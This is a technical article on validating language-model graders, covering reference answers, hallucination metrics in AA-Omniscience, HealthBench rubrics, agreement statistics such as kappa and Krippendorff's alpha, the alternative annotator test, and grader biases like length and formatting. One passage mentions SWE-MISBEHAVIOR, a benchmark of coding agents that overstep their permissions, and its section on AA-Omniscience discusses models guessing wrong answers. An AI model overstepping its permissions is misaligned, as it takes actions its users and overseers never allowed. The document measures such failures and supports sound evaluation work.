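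Without a correct reference, the graders agreed well with the human raters only on questions they could answer themselves. The strongest grader, GPT-4o, answered 68.1% of the BFF-Bench questions correctly. The study measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. On the questions GPT-4o had answered incorrectly, its kappa for picking the correct one of two responses fell from 0.86 to 0.16 when it used its own answer as the reference.

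A wrong reference is worse than none. On the questions GPT-4o could answer, kappa was 0.69 with a reference written by a person, 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a reference deliberately made wrong. Wrong references also occur by accident. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 GPT-4 answers that MT-Bench supplies as references for its mathematics and reasoning questions and found that 15 had a wrong result or invalid reasoning.

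Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model, could grade better with the human-written reference than GPT-4o could without one. These models are now old, and current ones can answer many more of the questions. But developers often test new models on questions near the limit of what any model can answer, where the grader is likely to have the same gaps in its knowledge as the tested model.

Reference answers can make grading worse on tasks with many acceptable answers. In Kumar and colleagues' tests on news summaries, giving the grader the article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error, but adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of that gain. The grader may have treated harmless differences from the reference as mistakes. On questions with a single answer, a reference helped, as it did in Krumdick and colleagues' study.

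### Accuracy and guessing in AA-Omniscience

A single factuality score can hide how a model behaves when it doesn't know the answer, even if every question has a correct reference answer. In AA-Omniscience, a test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, the model has no search tool and is instructed to answer only if it is confident. The original 6,000 questions cover 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software (Jackson, Keating et al., *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

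A grader compares each answer with the reference and puts it into one of four classes. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference is 24.8. "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and "I'm not certain" is not attempted. If the model gets c answers correct, p partially correct and i incorrect, and declines a questions, then

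- accuracy = c / (c + p + i + a)
- hallucination rate = i / (p + i + a)
- net score = 100 × (c − i) / (c + p + i + a).

Accuracy is the share of all questions the model got right, while the hallucination rate is the share of the remaining questions that it answered wrongly. When the test launched in 2025, Grok 4 and GPT-5 both had an accuracy of 39%, but the hallucination rate was 64% for Grok 4 and 81% for GPT-5. Grok 4 therefore gave about 39 wrong answers per 100 questions, and GPT-5 gave about 49.

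The two measures still rank the models of late 2026 differently. On the revised test, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and the highest net score, 67. It must then answer about 12% of all questions wrongly, which is more than half of the 21% it doesn't get right. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model by comparison, can come third with 8% because declining to answer takes much less knowledge than answering correctly.

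A developer can also reduce guessing without making the model less accurate. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and Artificial Analysis (2026) found no loss of accuracy.

The name "hallucination rate" is easy to misread as the share of a model's answers that are false. A model with 40% accuracy and a hallucination rate of 20% would answer 12% of all questions wrongly, the same share as Fable 5.2. The net score is also flawed, because a model that declined every question would score 0, and Jackson and colleagues calculate that it would have ranked fourth of the 36 models they first tested. The results also depend on how the grader treats borderline answers. If it marked "25" as incorrect, the hallucination rate would rise while accuracy stayed the same.

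### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025 to grade model replies in 5,000 medical conversations. Physicians wrote a rubric for each conversation, and together the rubrics contain 48,562 distinct criteria, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each criterion belongs to one of five axes: accuracy, completeness, context awareness, communication quality and instruction following. HealthBench deducts points for harmful advice or missing warnings under whichever of these axes applies, because it has no separate axis for safety.

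Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points. The grader decides whether the reply meets each one, and a script adds up the points for the criteria met and divides by the sum of the positive points. Ravichandran and colleagues illustrate this with a clinician's question about a haemophilia patient who keeps bleeding into a joint while their blood pressure falls.

| Criterion | Points | Met? | Earned |
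|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call for help in the first sentence or two | +10 | No | 0 |
| Fails to direct the user to emergency help | −10 | Yes | −10 |
| Mentions giving fluids | +7 | Yes | +7 |
| Gives a specific dose of clotting factor | +8 | No | 0 |

The reply earns −3 of 25 possible points, or −0.12, which Ravichandran and colleagues' version of the formula raises to 0. If the reply had opened by telling the clinician to call for help, it would have earned 17 points, or 0.68. The rubric counts this omission twice, which lowers the total by 20 points and outweighs everything else in the reply. The physicians thus made an urgent safety failure dominate a score without adding a separate safety axis.

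To check the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge replies against 34 "consensus" criteria, which apply to many conversations. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) counts 60,896 judgments from 186 physicians on 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply and one criterion. OpenAI measured agreement with macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". Its grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.709. The physicians judged criteria to be met 77% of the time, so a grader that always answered "met" would agree with them that often but have a macro F1 of only about 0.44.

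In a recheck that supports the figure, *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) ran GPT-4.1 on 3,000 of the cases and got 0.707. *MeditronFO* (2026) reports 0.672 for physicians compared with one another in the same way, and 0.698 for a different grader, Gemma-4-31B. By this measure, both models grade about as well as a physician.

The two graders nevertheless give very different benchmark scores. *MeditronFO* reports that Gemma scored one OpenAI model 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's published result on the full benchmark, and 11.6 points higher on the hardest 1,000 conversations. Gemma was more lenient on criteria written for a single conversation. The physicians' check could not reveal this because it covered only the 34 shared criteria. A grader validated on one type of criterion may not work as well on another, and HealthBench scores from different graders are not comparable.

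Physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the cases. Borgohain and Mariathas found that differences in how strictly physicians graded accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in labels, and the choice of criterion for 15.8%. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a conversation lacked important information, but didn't rise when the medicine itself was uncertain. Developers may therefore get somewhat better labels by rewriting vague conversations, although missing information explains only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

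OpenAI followed HealthBench with HealthBench Professional, which Hicks, Trofimov and colleagues (2026) introduced for questions from clinicians. About a third of its examples come from physicians who were trying to make models fail. The test has 525 cases and adjusts scores for reply length, as *InclusionMed* (2026) explains. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 within OpenAI's product for clinicians, while replies written by physicians scored 43.7. The physicians had unlimited time and web access. However, the score measures how many points of a rubric a written reply covers, so a doctor would lose marks for omitting what a colleague already knows.

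In June 2026, OpenAI also published *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT*, which includes a comparison made without an automated grader. A panel of physicians rated 3,500 replies separately for accuracy, communication, completeness, instruction following and usefulness for health decisions. They rated GPT-5.5 Instant above older models and other physicians on these criteria.

### Spill-over between dimensions

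Separate scores are useful only if the grader keeps the dimensions apart. Spill-over occurs when a quality that the rubric excludes from a dimension changes its score. For instance, a confident tone may raise a factuality score, or a wrong date may lower a clarity score. Psychologists call the same mistake in people the halo effect. Krumdick and colleagues cite a finding by Feuer and colleagues that graders often ignore correctness when they judge quality. Length and style cause spill-over so often that they need separate treatment.

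Scores on two dimensions can rise and fall together without spill-over, because better models tend to write replies that are both clearer and more accurate. A developer can test for spill-over by editing replies. For example, they could take 200 accurate replies, change one date in each to a wrong one, and have the grader score both versions. Only the factuality score should fall. If the average clarity score drops from 4.2 to 3.8, that 0.4-point drop is spill-over.

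A common remedy is to ask about each dimension in a separate call, so the grader can't adjust one score to fit another it has just given. But the grader still reads the whole reply every time, so a confident tone can influence every score. *Does the Citation Matter?* sent each HealthBench criterion to the grader in a separate request but did not compare this with grading them together. RAND's list-of-items design made one call per item, but it also changed the rubric, so its mixed results don't isolate the effect of separate calls. Scoring five dimensions separately also takes five calls instead of one. Running the editing test once with a joint prompt and once with separate prompts would show a developer whether the extra calls are worthwhile for a particular grader.

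Some dimensions are also harder to score than others, even for careful raters. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (2026), raters of medical consultations agreed closely on whether the patient's history was complete and whether warning signs had come up, but poorly on how clearly the patient received information. High agreement on the total score therefore doesn't show that the communication score is reliable.

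### Choosing a rating scale

HealthBench's criteria are yes-or-no questions, but many rubrics ask for a number. *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scale affects how closely models' scores match people's. Twelve graduate students and six language models each scored 150 items, 25 from each of six benchmarks, on scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100. The researchers compared the average human and model scores using intraclass correlation, which equals 1 if the two are always the same and falls if one is consistently lower.

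| Scale | All six benchmarks | Sentence similarity | News summaries | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.905 | 0.582 | 0.517 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.878 | 0.463 | 0.570 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.928 | 0.567 | 0.470 |

The 0–5 scale did best overall, but its lead over 0–100 was very small, and 0–10 did best on MT-Bench. With 25 items per benchmark, such differences could easily be due to chance. The type of task had a much larger effect than the scale. Raters could give fractions on every scale, so the experiment compared ranges of numbers rather than how many options raters had, such as six or eleven. It did not test yes-or-no questions.

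Scores don't convert exactly from one scale to another. A grader that gives a reply 4 out of 5 won't always give it 8 out of 10. The average correlation between scores on the three scales, where 1 would be a perfect match, was 0.949 for judging whether text is toxic but only 0.740 on MT-Bench. A developer who changes the scale halfway through a project therefore has to score the older replies again.

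### Combining the dimensions

Developers often average the scores for safety, helpfulness and factuality to get a single number for comparing models. The average can hide a weak score on one dimension, and it doesn't show whether the failures fall on the same replies. Suppose two assistants each give 100 replies, of which 10 fail on safety, 10 on helpfulness and 10 on factuality. Both average 90%. If the first assistant's failures all fall on the same 10 replies, 90 of its replies pass on every dimension, but if the second assistant's failures fall on 30 different replies, only 70 do. The three separate pass rates wouldn't show this difference either, so developers should also report the share of replies that pass on every dimension.

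Some benchmarks use the share of replies that meet every criterion as their main score. One is GDP.pdf, which tests how well models read professional documents. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra led in September 2026 with 33.2%. The benchmark has 1,275 criteria for 100 documents, or about 13 each. A model that met each of 13 criteria 92% of the time, independently of the others, would meet all 13 only 34% of the time, so a model can score low under this rule even if it meets most of the criteria.

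The same arithmetic magnifies the grader's mistakes. If a grader wrongly fails 2% of the criteria that a reply meets, a perfect reply with 13 criteria has a 23% chance of getting no credit. A minimum standard works better when it covers only the failures that matter most. According to Artificial Analysis, Harvey LAB-AA, a test of legal work, gives no credit to a reply that contains a material hallucination, even if it passes everything else. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark with 30 criteria per case, gives zero credit only when a reply falls below a minimum of 10, a threshold its developers calibrated with physicians.

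Adding up scores on separate criteria can also weaken agreement with people. In *LiveMedBench* (2026), a grader had a macro F1 of 0.76 on single criteria, higher than that of HealthBench's grader, but its total scores for whole cases correlated only 0.54 with the physicians' scores. A developer who reports totals has to validate them as well as the criteria.

A profile reports every dimension separately, so readers can choose their own weights when their priorities differ from those built into a published total. In version 5 of its Intelligence Index, Artificial Analysis (2026) gives AA-Omniscience accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucinations 5%. If the hallucination score is 100 minus the hallucination rate, a 20-point fall in that rate raises the total as much as a 10-point rise in accuracy. A hospital choosing an assistant might well prefer the opposite weights, but it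 can apply them only if both scores are public.

Developers can also ask people for overall ratings and fit the weights that best predict them, as *AutoMetrics* does. LLM-Rubric does this in a more elaborate way. Fitted weights work poorly for rare failures. If only 5 of 1,000 rated replies breach the safety policy, the data contain almost no information about how much a breach should count, and the fitted weight could be near zero. A developer who fits weights for helpfulness and factuality can still treat safety as a minimum standard.

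## Measuring agreement between graders and human raters

Raw agreement can be the same for a grader that detects bad responses and one that doesn't. Suppose human raters pass 90 of 100 responses and fail 10. A grader that passes every response agrees with the raters on 90 of them. A grader that passes 84 of the 90 responses the raters passed, and fails 6 of the 10 they failed, also agrees with them on 90.

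### Agreement beyond chance

Cohen's kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement two raters would reach by chance, if each kept the same overall pass rate but assigned passes at random:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The humans pass 90% of the responses and the lenient grader passes 100%. By chance, both would pass a response 0.9 × 1 = 90% of the time and both would fail it 0.1 × 0 = 0% of the time, so chance agreement is 0.9. Observed agreement is also 0.9, so kappa is (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0. The selective grader passes 88% of the responses, so its chance agreement is 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.12 = 0.804 and its kappa is (0.9 − 0.804) / (1 − 0.804) = 0.49.

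Kappa can also be zero when two careful raters agree on almost everything. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), two people scoring a set of models agreed on 13 of 14, but their kappa was 0.00. This happens whenever one rater gives every item the same score. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026) reports the same result for people checking a language model's output, which was nearly always correct.

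The problem is common in safety work because violations are rare. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark of coding agents that overstep their permissions, found kappas near or below zero for several graders that mostly agreed with the human raters. It attributes the low values largely to the rarity of two kinds of violation. But the graders are supposed to find those violations, and the low values may also mean that they don't do so reliably.

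A grader's kappa can vary widely with the pass rate, which is the share of responses that are good. A grader with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity has a kappa of 0.80 if half the responses are good, 0.59 if 90% are good, and 0.14 if 99% are good. Researchers often call a kappa of 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial", but these labels mean little without the pass rate. Developers should report sensitivity, specificity and the number of bad responses in the sample alongside kappa.

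### Alpha, AC2 and rank correlation

The table applies several other measures to the two graders from the opening example.

| Measure | Passes everything | Selective |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.00 | 0.49 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | −0.05 | 0.49 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Spearman's rank correlation | undefined | 0.49 |

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters, allows missing ratings, and can treat ratings of 3 and 4 as a smaller disagreement than ratings of 1 and 4. Like kappa, it can be very low when one label dominates.

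Gwet's AC2 avoids this by estimating chance agreement differently. AC1 is the version for unordered labels. For pass/fail labels, its chance agreement is 2q(1 − q), where q is the average of the two raters' pass rates. For the grader that passes everything, q is 0.95 and chance agreement is only 0.095, so AC1 is 0.89. Pradhan, Ortan and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend AC2 for choosing graders when the ratings are skewed. This advice is risky because the useless grader in the table has a slightly higher AC1 than the useful one. A high AC1 can show that two raters mostly gave the same labels, but a grader can achieve that without finding rare failures.

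Rank correlation measures whether two raters put the responses in the same order. Spearman's rho correlates the ranks the two raters give each response, and Kendall's tau compares how many pairs of responses they order the same way with how many they order differently. Neither is affected by consistent harshness, so a grader that always gives one point less than the human rater has a perfect rank correlation even though the two never give the same score.

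Pradhan and colleagues tested graders on legal search at Bloomberg, using a four-point scale. LLaMA2-70B gave the same score as people only 26% of the time and had a kappa of 0.07, but its Spearman correlation was 0.68. Claude 3 Opus matched the human score more often (40%) but had a slightly lower correlation (0.64). LLaMA2-70B might therefore be better for deciding which of two documents is more relevant, but worse for reporting how many documents score 3 or higher. Researchers can also use human labels to correct a constant offset in a grader's scores, but not a wrong ranking.

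Percent agreement and kappa are comparable only if they cover the same responses. Norman and colleagues found that graders with about 85% agreement on MT-Bench had a kappa of only about 0.48. Most of the gap probably comes from ties, which the 85% leaves out, though Norman and colleagues attribute it to chance agreement. In the original MT-Bench study, GPT-4's agreement fell from 85% to 66% when ties were counted. If the three labels (A wins, B wins, tie) are equally common, 85% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.78 and 66% to a kappa of 0.49.

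### A grader's agreement with itself

Test-retest reliability is a grader's agreement with itself when it grades the same responses again. Norman and colleagues ran 16 graders three to five times on each item, with temperature set to zero and caching disabled. Average reliability was 0.94 on MT-Bench and 0.91 on the harder JudgeBench.

Low reliability is a clear warning, because a grader that reverses its verdict can't match a fixed human label both times. High reliability proves much less, since a grader that passes everything would agree with itself every time. Qwen 3 8B had the highest reliability on MT-Bench, 0.992, but its kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.289, the third lowest of 21 graders. It also chose the reply in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, even though each pair ran in both orders. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs reduces random errors but not consistent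 ones like this.

### Judge's Verdict

*Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior et al., 2025) tests whether graders whose scores correlate well with people's also give the same scores. Three experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer and scored it 0, 0.5 or 1. The graders, 54 models, did the same task and had to pass two tests.

The first test required a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 graders passed. The researchers explain that this isn't enough, because a grader that scores 0.3 points too low could have a correlation of 0.95 with human scores but a kappa of only 0.45.

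The second test therefore used kappa. The experts had an average kappa of 0.801 with one another. A grader counted as "human-like" if its average kappa with the experts was within one standard deviation of the experts' own average, and 23 graders qualified. Four more, labeled "super-consistent", scored above that range. The other nine scored below it and failed, including GPT-4o, which had a correlation of 0.818 and a kappa of 0.728.

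The argument against relying on correlation is sound, but the results hardly demonstrate it. All 27 graders that passed had a correlation of at least 0.826, and the nine that failed had 0.823 or less, so raising the correlation threshold to 0.825 would have selected the same graders. The second test is also very sensitive to small differences, because it estimates the standard deviation from only three pairs of experts. Qwen2.5-32B passed with a kappa of 0.753, while Mixtral-8x7B failed with 0.754.

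The study does not establish whether super-consistent graders are more reliable than people or miss subtleties that people notice. They may also match the majority more often than any one expert does, which raises agreement for the reason given in the MT-Bench study.

### The alternative annotator test

A developer usually wants to know whether a grader can replace a human rater, which can't be determined from a fixed level of kappa. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test that compares the grader with each rater directly ("annotator" means rater). The test needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 responses. With raters Ana, Ben and Cara, it works as follows.

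1. Set Ana's ratings aside. For each response, measure how closely the grader agrees with Ben and Cara, and how closely Ana agrees with them.
2. Count the share of responses on which the grader does at least as well as Ana, and the share on which Ana does at least as well as the grader. Ties count towards both.
3. Subtract an allowance, ε, from Ana's share, because human ratings cost more. The grader beats Ana if its share is significantly higher than what remains.
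4. Repeat this with Ben and then Cara set aside, and correct for having run several significance tests.
5. The grader passes if it beats at least half of the raters.

Suppose that on 100 responses, the grader and Ana do equally well on 70, the grader does better on 14, and Ana does better on 16. The grader's share is 84% and Ana's is 86%. Calderon and colleagues set ε at 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, so the verdict can depend on which kind of rater Ana is. If she is an expert, the grader's share must be significantly above 66% (86% minus 20 points), and 84% is. If she is a crowd worker, it must be significantly above 76%, and with 100 responses, 84% isn't quite enough.

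The allowance makes the test easier to pass against experts, where a grader's mistakes may matter most. This makes sense if the question is whether hiring another expert is worth the money, but passing doesn't show that the grader is as accurate as an expert. A developer who needs to know whether it is should set ε to zero.

Calderon and colleagues applied the test to ten datasets, including restaurant reviews, summaries and images of skin lesions. They used six models from 2024 and four prompting techniques: a plain prompt, a prompt with four worked examples, step-by-step reasoning, and a vote among several models or prompts. With the plain prompt, at least one model passed on each of eight datasets, but none passed on MT-Bench or on SummEval, a set of rated summaries. With worked examples added, two models passed on SummEval. Step-by-step reasoning made the graders worse in 45% of cases.

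The failure on MT-Bench is surprising because Zheng and colleagues found high agreement there, but it doesn't prove that the graders were worse than the raters. The MT-Bench data had only about two ratings per item, so removing one rater often left a single person to compare with, and noisy comparisons make the test hard to pass.

Results also differed between dimensions. On the skin images, all the models tested passed the test for questions about colour but had trouble with shape. On SummEval, most passed for coherence and relevance but failed for consistency and fluency. A developer who scores several dimensions therefore has to run the test for each one.

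### A test for changing groups of raters

The alternative annotator test requires the same people to rate every response, which large projects can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. The method repeatedly draws a random sample of responses with three human labels each, replaces one label per response with the grader's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The grader passes only if the samples show, with 95% confidence, that any loss of agreement is smaller than a set allowance. By default, disagreement (1 − alpha) may rise by a tenth, so an alpha of 0.60 among the humans may fall to 0.56.

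With step-by-step prompts, graders passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. Four other combinations failed because the results were too uncertain, even though average agreement didn't fall. The number of passes rose to 95 when each model used its best prompt for the dataset, but picking the best of up to five prompts after seeing the results gives a model several chances to pass by luck. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of 20 datasets with at least one prompt. All 11 models tested on restaurant reviews passed. None passed on a dataset about loneliness, where alpha among the humans was 0.90 and replacing one of the three human labels with a model's lowered it to 0.61 at best.

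Passing the test means little when the human raters barely agree with one another. In one set of preferences between computer-generated voices, alpha among the humans was 0.01, so replacing a person with a grader could hardly lower agreement. In simulations, even a grader that answered at random sometimes passed when human agreement was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2.

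### What human labels are evidence of

When a rater marks a date in a reply as wrong, the label is evidence about a fact, and the rater can be mistaken. A preference for one travel article over another is evidence of the rater's taste. A "toxic" label depends on both the comment and how the rater understands the word.

Many studies validate a grader by showing that it agrees with people about as well as people agree with one another. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), the grader's kappa with five experts' combined labels on one dimension was 0.77, and the kappas between pairs of experts ranged from 0.62 to 0.88. This is good evidence that the grader can do that task. *Beyond Social Pressure* (2026), which tests whether models give in to misleading arguments, makes a similar comparison, but kappa was only 0.395 between two people and 0.405 to 0.469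 between people and the grader. The paper attributes most of the disagreement to borderline cases. That is plausible, but the comparison used only 30 responses, and two inconsistent raters would produce similar figures.

The comparison can also be unfair to the humans. Suppose every rater labels 80% of responses correctly, and so does the grader, with independent errors. Two people then agree on 68% of the responses. But a majority vote of three people is correct 90% of the time, and the grader agrees with the vote on 74%. The grader appears to beat the humans only because it was compared with a more accurate label. A study by He and colleagues found that combining labels in this way often makes graders appear to match or surpass people when the raters disagree. The remedy is to compare each person, and then the grader, with the combined label of the other people.

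Disagreement among human raters can't always explain a grader's errors. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's scores on 300 responses had an average correlation of 0.967 with one another. When raters agree this closely, noise in their scores is unlikely to account for a large gap between them and a grader.

### Rating indeterminacy

A rater sometimes finds more than one label reasonable. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) study what happens when the rating form allows only one. They call all the labels a rater considers reasonable the "response set".

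Suppose a comment is either a friendly joke or an insult, depending on who wrote it. The table shows how people and two graders, G and H, might respond.

| Rater | Labels considered reasonable | Label chosen if only one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| People | Toxic, not toxic | Not toxic |
| Grader G | Toxic, not toxic | Toxic |
| Grader H | Not toxic | Not toxic |

If raters may give only one label, H agrees with them and G doesn't, even though G recognises both readings, as the raters do, and H misses one. A website that wants to remove anything that could reasonably be read as toxic should choose G, but the usual agreement measures would lead it to choose H. Collecting more single labels might help if the grader merely lacked knowledge, but it wouldn't help here, because if every rater answers "not toxic", the developer can't tell whether they all ruled out "toxic" or all found both labels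 reasonable.

Guerdan and colleagues tested eight commercial models on 11 tasks, including relevance, factual consistency and toxicity. They had each model rate every item ten times, both with a single label and with a response set, which contains every label the model considers acceptable. The models differed widely in how they chose the single label. When a model chose the negative label for a summary's fluency, the chance that it would also have accepted the positive label ranged from about 0.1 to 0.53, depending on the model.

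These differences changed which grader looked best. On toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh of eight when raters gave single labels. When the researchers instead compared the decisions that would follow from the response sets, Mistral Small ranked first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 30% worse.

Guerdan and colleagues calculated the human response sets in this comparison rather than collecting them from raters, because the existing datasets contained only single labels. They tried different assumptions about how often people who chose the negative label would also have accepted the positive one. Each time, they applied the same probability to every item in a task, although people are probably less certain about some items than others. The study shows that relying on single labels can lead to choosing the wrong grader, but not how often this happens in practice.

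It makes four recommendations:

- Write instructions that cover ambiguous cases. For example, add a "maybe" option and tell raters to use it when both "yes" and "no" are reasonable.
- If this isn't possible, ask people and graders for every reasonable label. Then compare the share of ratings that include each label. If 60% of people and 50% of the grader's runs include "toxic", and 80% and 90% include "not toxic", the squared error is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02.
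- If single labels already exist, collect both kinds of rating for a small sample and use it to estimate the missing response sets. In the experiments, 100 items worked almost as well as complete data.
- If only single labels are available, compare how often people and the grader choose each label on an item, rather than reducing the human ratings to a majority vote.

A "maybe" option is the easiest of these remedies, but it only records the ambiguity, so the developer still has to decide whether a "maybe" counts as a failure. Asking for every reasonable label takes raters more effort and doesn't work for continuous scores, such as a rating from 1 to 100.

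### Criteria drift and EvalGen

Clear instructions are hard to write in advance, because raters often discover what they want only by looking at responses. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues call this criteria drift in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and writes several possible checks for each, as code or as grader prompts. The user marks some outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

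Nine people who build products with language models used the tool to evaluate a model that extracted up to three well-known names from each of 100 tweets. As they graded, several wanted to add criteria for mistakes they hadn't expected. They also reinterpreted existing criteria. Two people first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided to accept outputs in which most items were proper nouns. One participant knowingly gave a bad mark to an acceptable output to stay consistent with earlier marks.

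Participants also understood the same criterion differently. All nine participants wanted no hashtags in the output. One took this to mean that the model shouldn't extract "Nike" from "#Nike" at all, while another wanted the name without the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which looked for the symbol, so it satisfied only the second. Participants' answers on whether the checks matched their marks ranged from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale.

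Criteria drift makes human labels harder to use as a standard. If a rater relaxes a criterion halfway through, the labels reflect two rubrics, and a grader that follows either rubric perfectly will disagree with some of the labels. Drift can also bias a comparison between assistants. If a developer revises the rubric after reading assistant A's responses, the new version may favour A's habits over B's.

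A fixed rubric avoids this inconsistency but can miss problems nobody foresaw. *RubricCraft* (2026) lists several benchmarks that treat a published rubric as the correct standard, including HealthBench and GDPval (a test of professional work). More recent tools, such as the one in *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), develop the criteria from the outputs.

Shankar and colleagues suspect that raters' criteria may never settle completely, and they compare raters to judges who refine the law case by case. Their study can't confirm this, because each person spent at most 40 minutes on one small task. For a single comparison, a developer can revise the rubric on a pilot sample that includes responses from every model, then stop changing it and rate the pilot responses again. The developer should then measure agreement on new responses, because a rubric adjusted to the pilot sample will fit that sample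 unusually well.

### Shared mistakes and missing expertise

Even perfect agreement under a clear rubric can't reveal mistakes that the grader and raters share. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), people evaluating chatbot answers tended to judge credibility by the number of sources rather than by whether the sources were real or relevant. Over two rounds, they became more familiar with the criteria but not necessarily more accurate. If an LLM grader also gives higher scores to answers with more sources, the grader and raters will both pass an answer with five invented references, and kappa will rise.

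Agreement is a better guide to accuracy when the raters are usually right. Omar and colleagues checked this on a set of small photographs with known labels, such as "cat" or "truck", which individual people identified correctly 94% of the time. Nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as the people, and eight of these passed the replacement test. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed. Agreement is a weaker guide on tasks that few people can do well, such as spotting a wrong drug dose.

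Low agreement with raters who lack expertise doesn't show that the grader is wrong. In RAND's study, GPT-4.1 came closer to the expert scores on essays than the non-experts did, so a developer who used the non-experts as the standard would have counted some of its correct scores as errors. For this situation, Calderon and colleagues describe a version of their test that uses a single expert as the standard.

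A developer who can't afford many expert labels can test the raters by adding responses with known errors, such as an invented reference or a wrong dose, to the sample without telling them. If the raters miss 15 of 20 wrong doses, their agreement with the grader on the other medical responses is weak evidence of whether the doses in those responses are safe.

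## Systematic errors in model-based grading

A grader's random errors vary from one response to the next and largely cancel in an average. Systematic errors follow some feature of the response or the prompt, so they remain however many responses the grader scores. Suppose a grader's scores on a 10-point scale are each off by a random amount, typically one point. Over 10,000 responses, the average is off by only about 0.01 (1/√10,000). Suppose the grader also adds half a point to any response with bullet points. If 80% of assistant A's responses have bullet points and 20% of B's do, A gains 0.4 points on average and B gains 0.1. This gives A a false lead of 0.3 points, which grading more responses won't remove.

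A systematic error does not distort a comparison between two assistants if it affects both equally. A grader that takes a point off every reply lowers both averages by a point and does not change the difference between them. But even random errors shift pass rates. If a grader reverses 10% of its verdicts at random, an assistant with a true pass rate of 80% gets a measured pass rate of 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%.

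### Four biases and the tests that isolate them

To find a systematic error, a developer changes one feature of the material, keeps everything else the same, and sees whether the verdict moves.

| Bias | What the grader favours | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Position | The reply in a particular place in the prompt | Swap the order, or show the same reply twice |
| Length | The longer reply, whatever it contains | Pad a reply with words that add nothing |
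| Formatting | A particular layout | Present the same content as plain prose and with headings and bullet points |
| Self-preference | Replies from the grader's own model or model family | Have graders from different families score the same replies |

Self-preference is the hardest error to isolate because nobody can change which model wrote a reply and keep the reply the same. If a grader prefers replies from its own model family, those replies may simply be better. Developers can compare its scores with those of a grader from another family. Graders can also favour language models that rank text as well as those that write it. Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025), in *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, found that LLM graders significantly favoured search systems that use language models to rank documents.

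These tests also need a measure of random variation between runs. In *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation*, Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar (2026) measured this by running their graders five times on the same material. They separately measured how far the scores moved when a model reformatted or reworded the replies. Their method then pulls the scores towards a central value and adds random noise, calibrated so that such edits will rarely change the results by more than a chosen amount. The adjusted scores correlated with the original rankings at 0.61 to 0.99. The method stops readers from relying on differences that formatting could have caused, but it doesn't make the remaining differences correct, and its guarantee doesn't cover biases larger than those the developer measured.

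### The replication of 2026

Most of the well-known findings on these biases come from graders of 2023 and 2024. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, April 2026) tested whether these findings still held for five newer models. The experiments ran from April to June 2025, so those models have since been superseded too.

Soumik built pairs of replies that were equally good, so an unbiased grader should call each pair a tie. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the grader chose the reply it was suspected of favoring, minus the share in which it chose the other. If a grader picks the longer reply in 30 of 50 pairs, picks the shorter in 10, and calls 10 ties, its length bias is (30 − 10) / 50 = +0.40. The formatting test compared plain prose with markdown, a simple notation for headings, bullet points and bold text.

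| Grader | Bias towards longer replies | Bias towards markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
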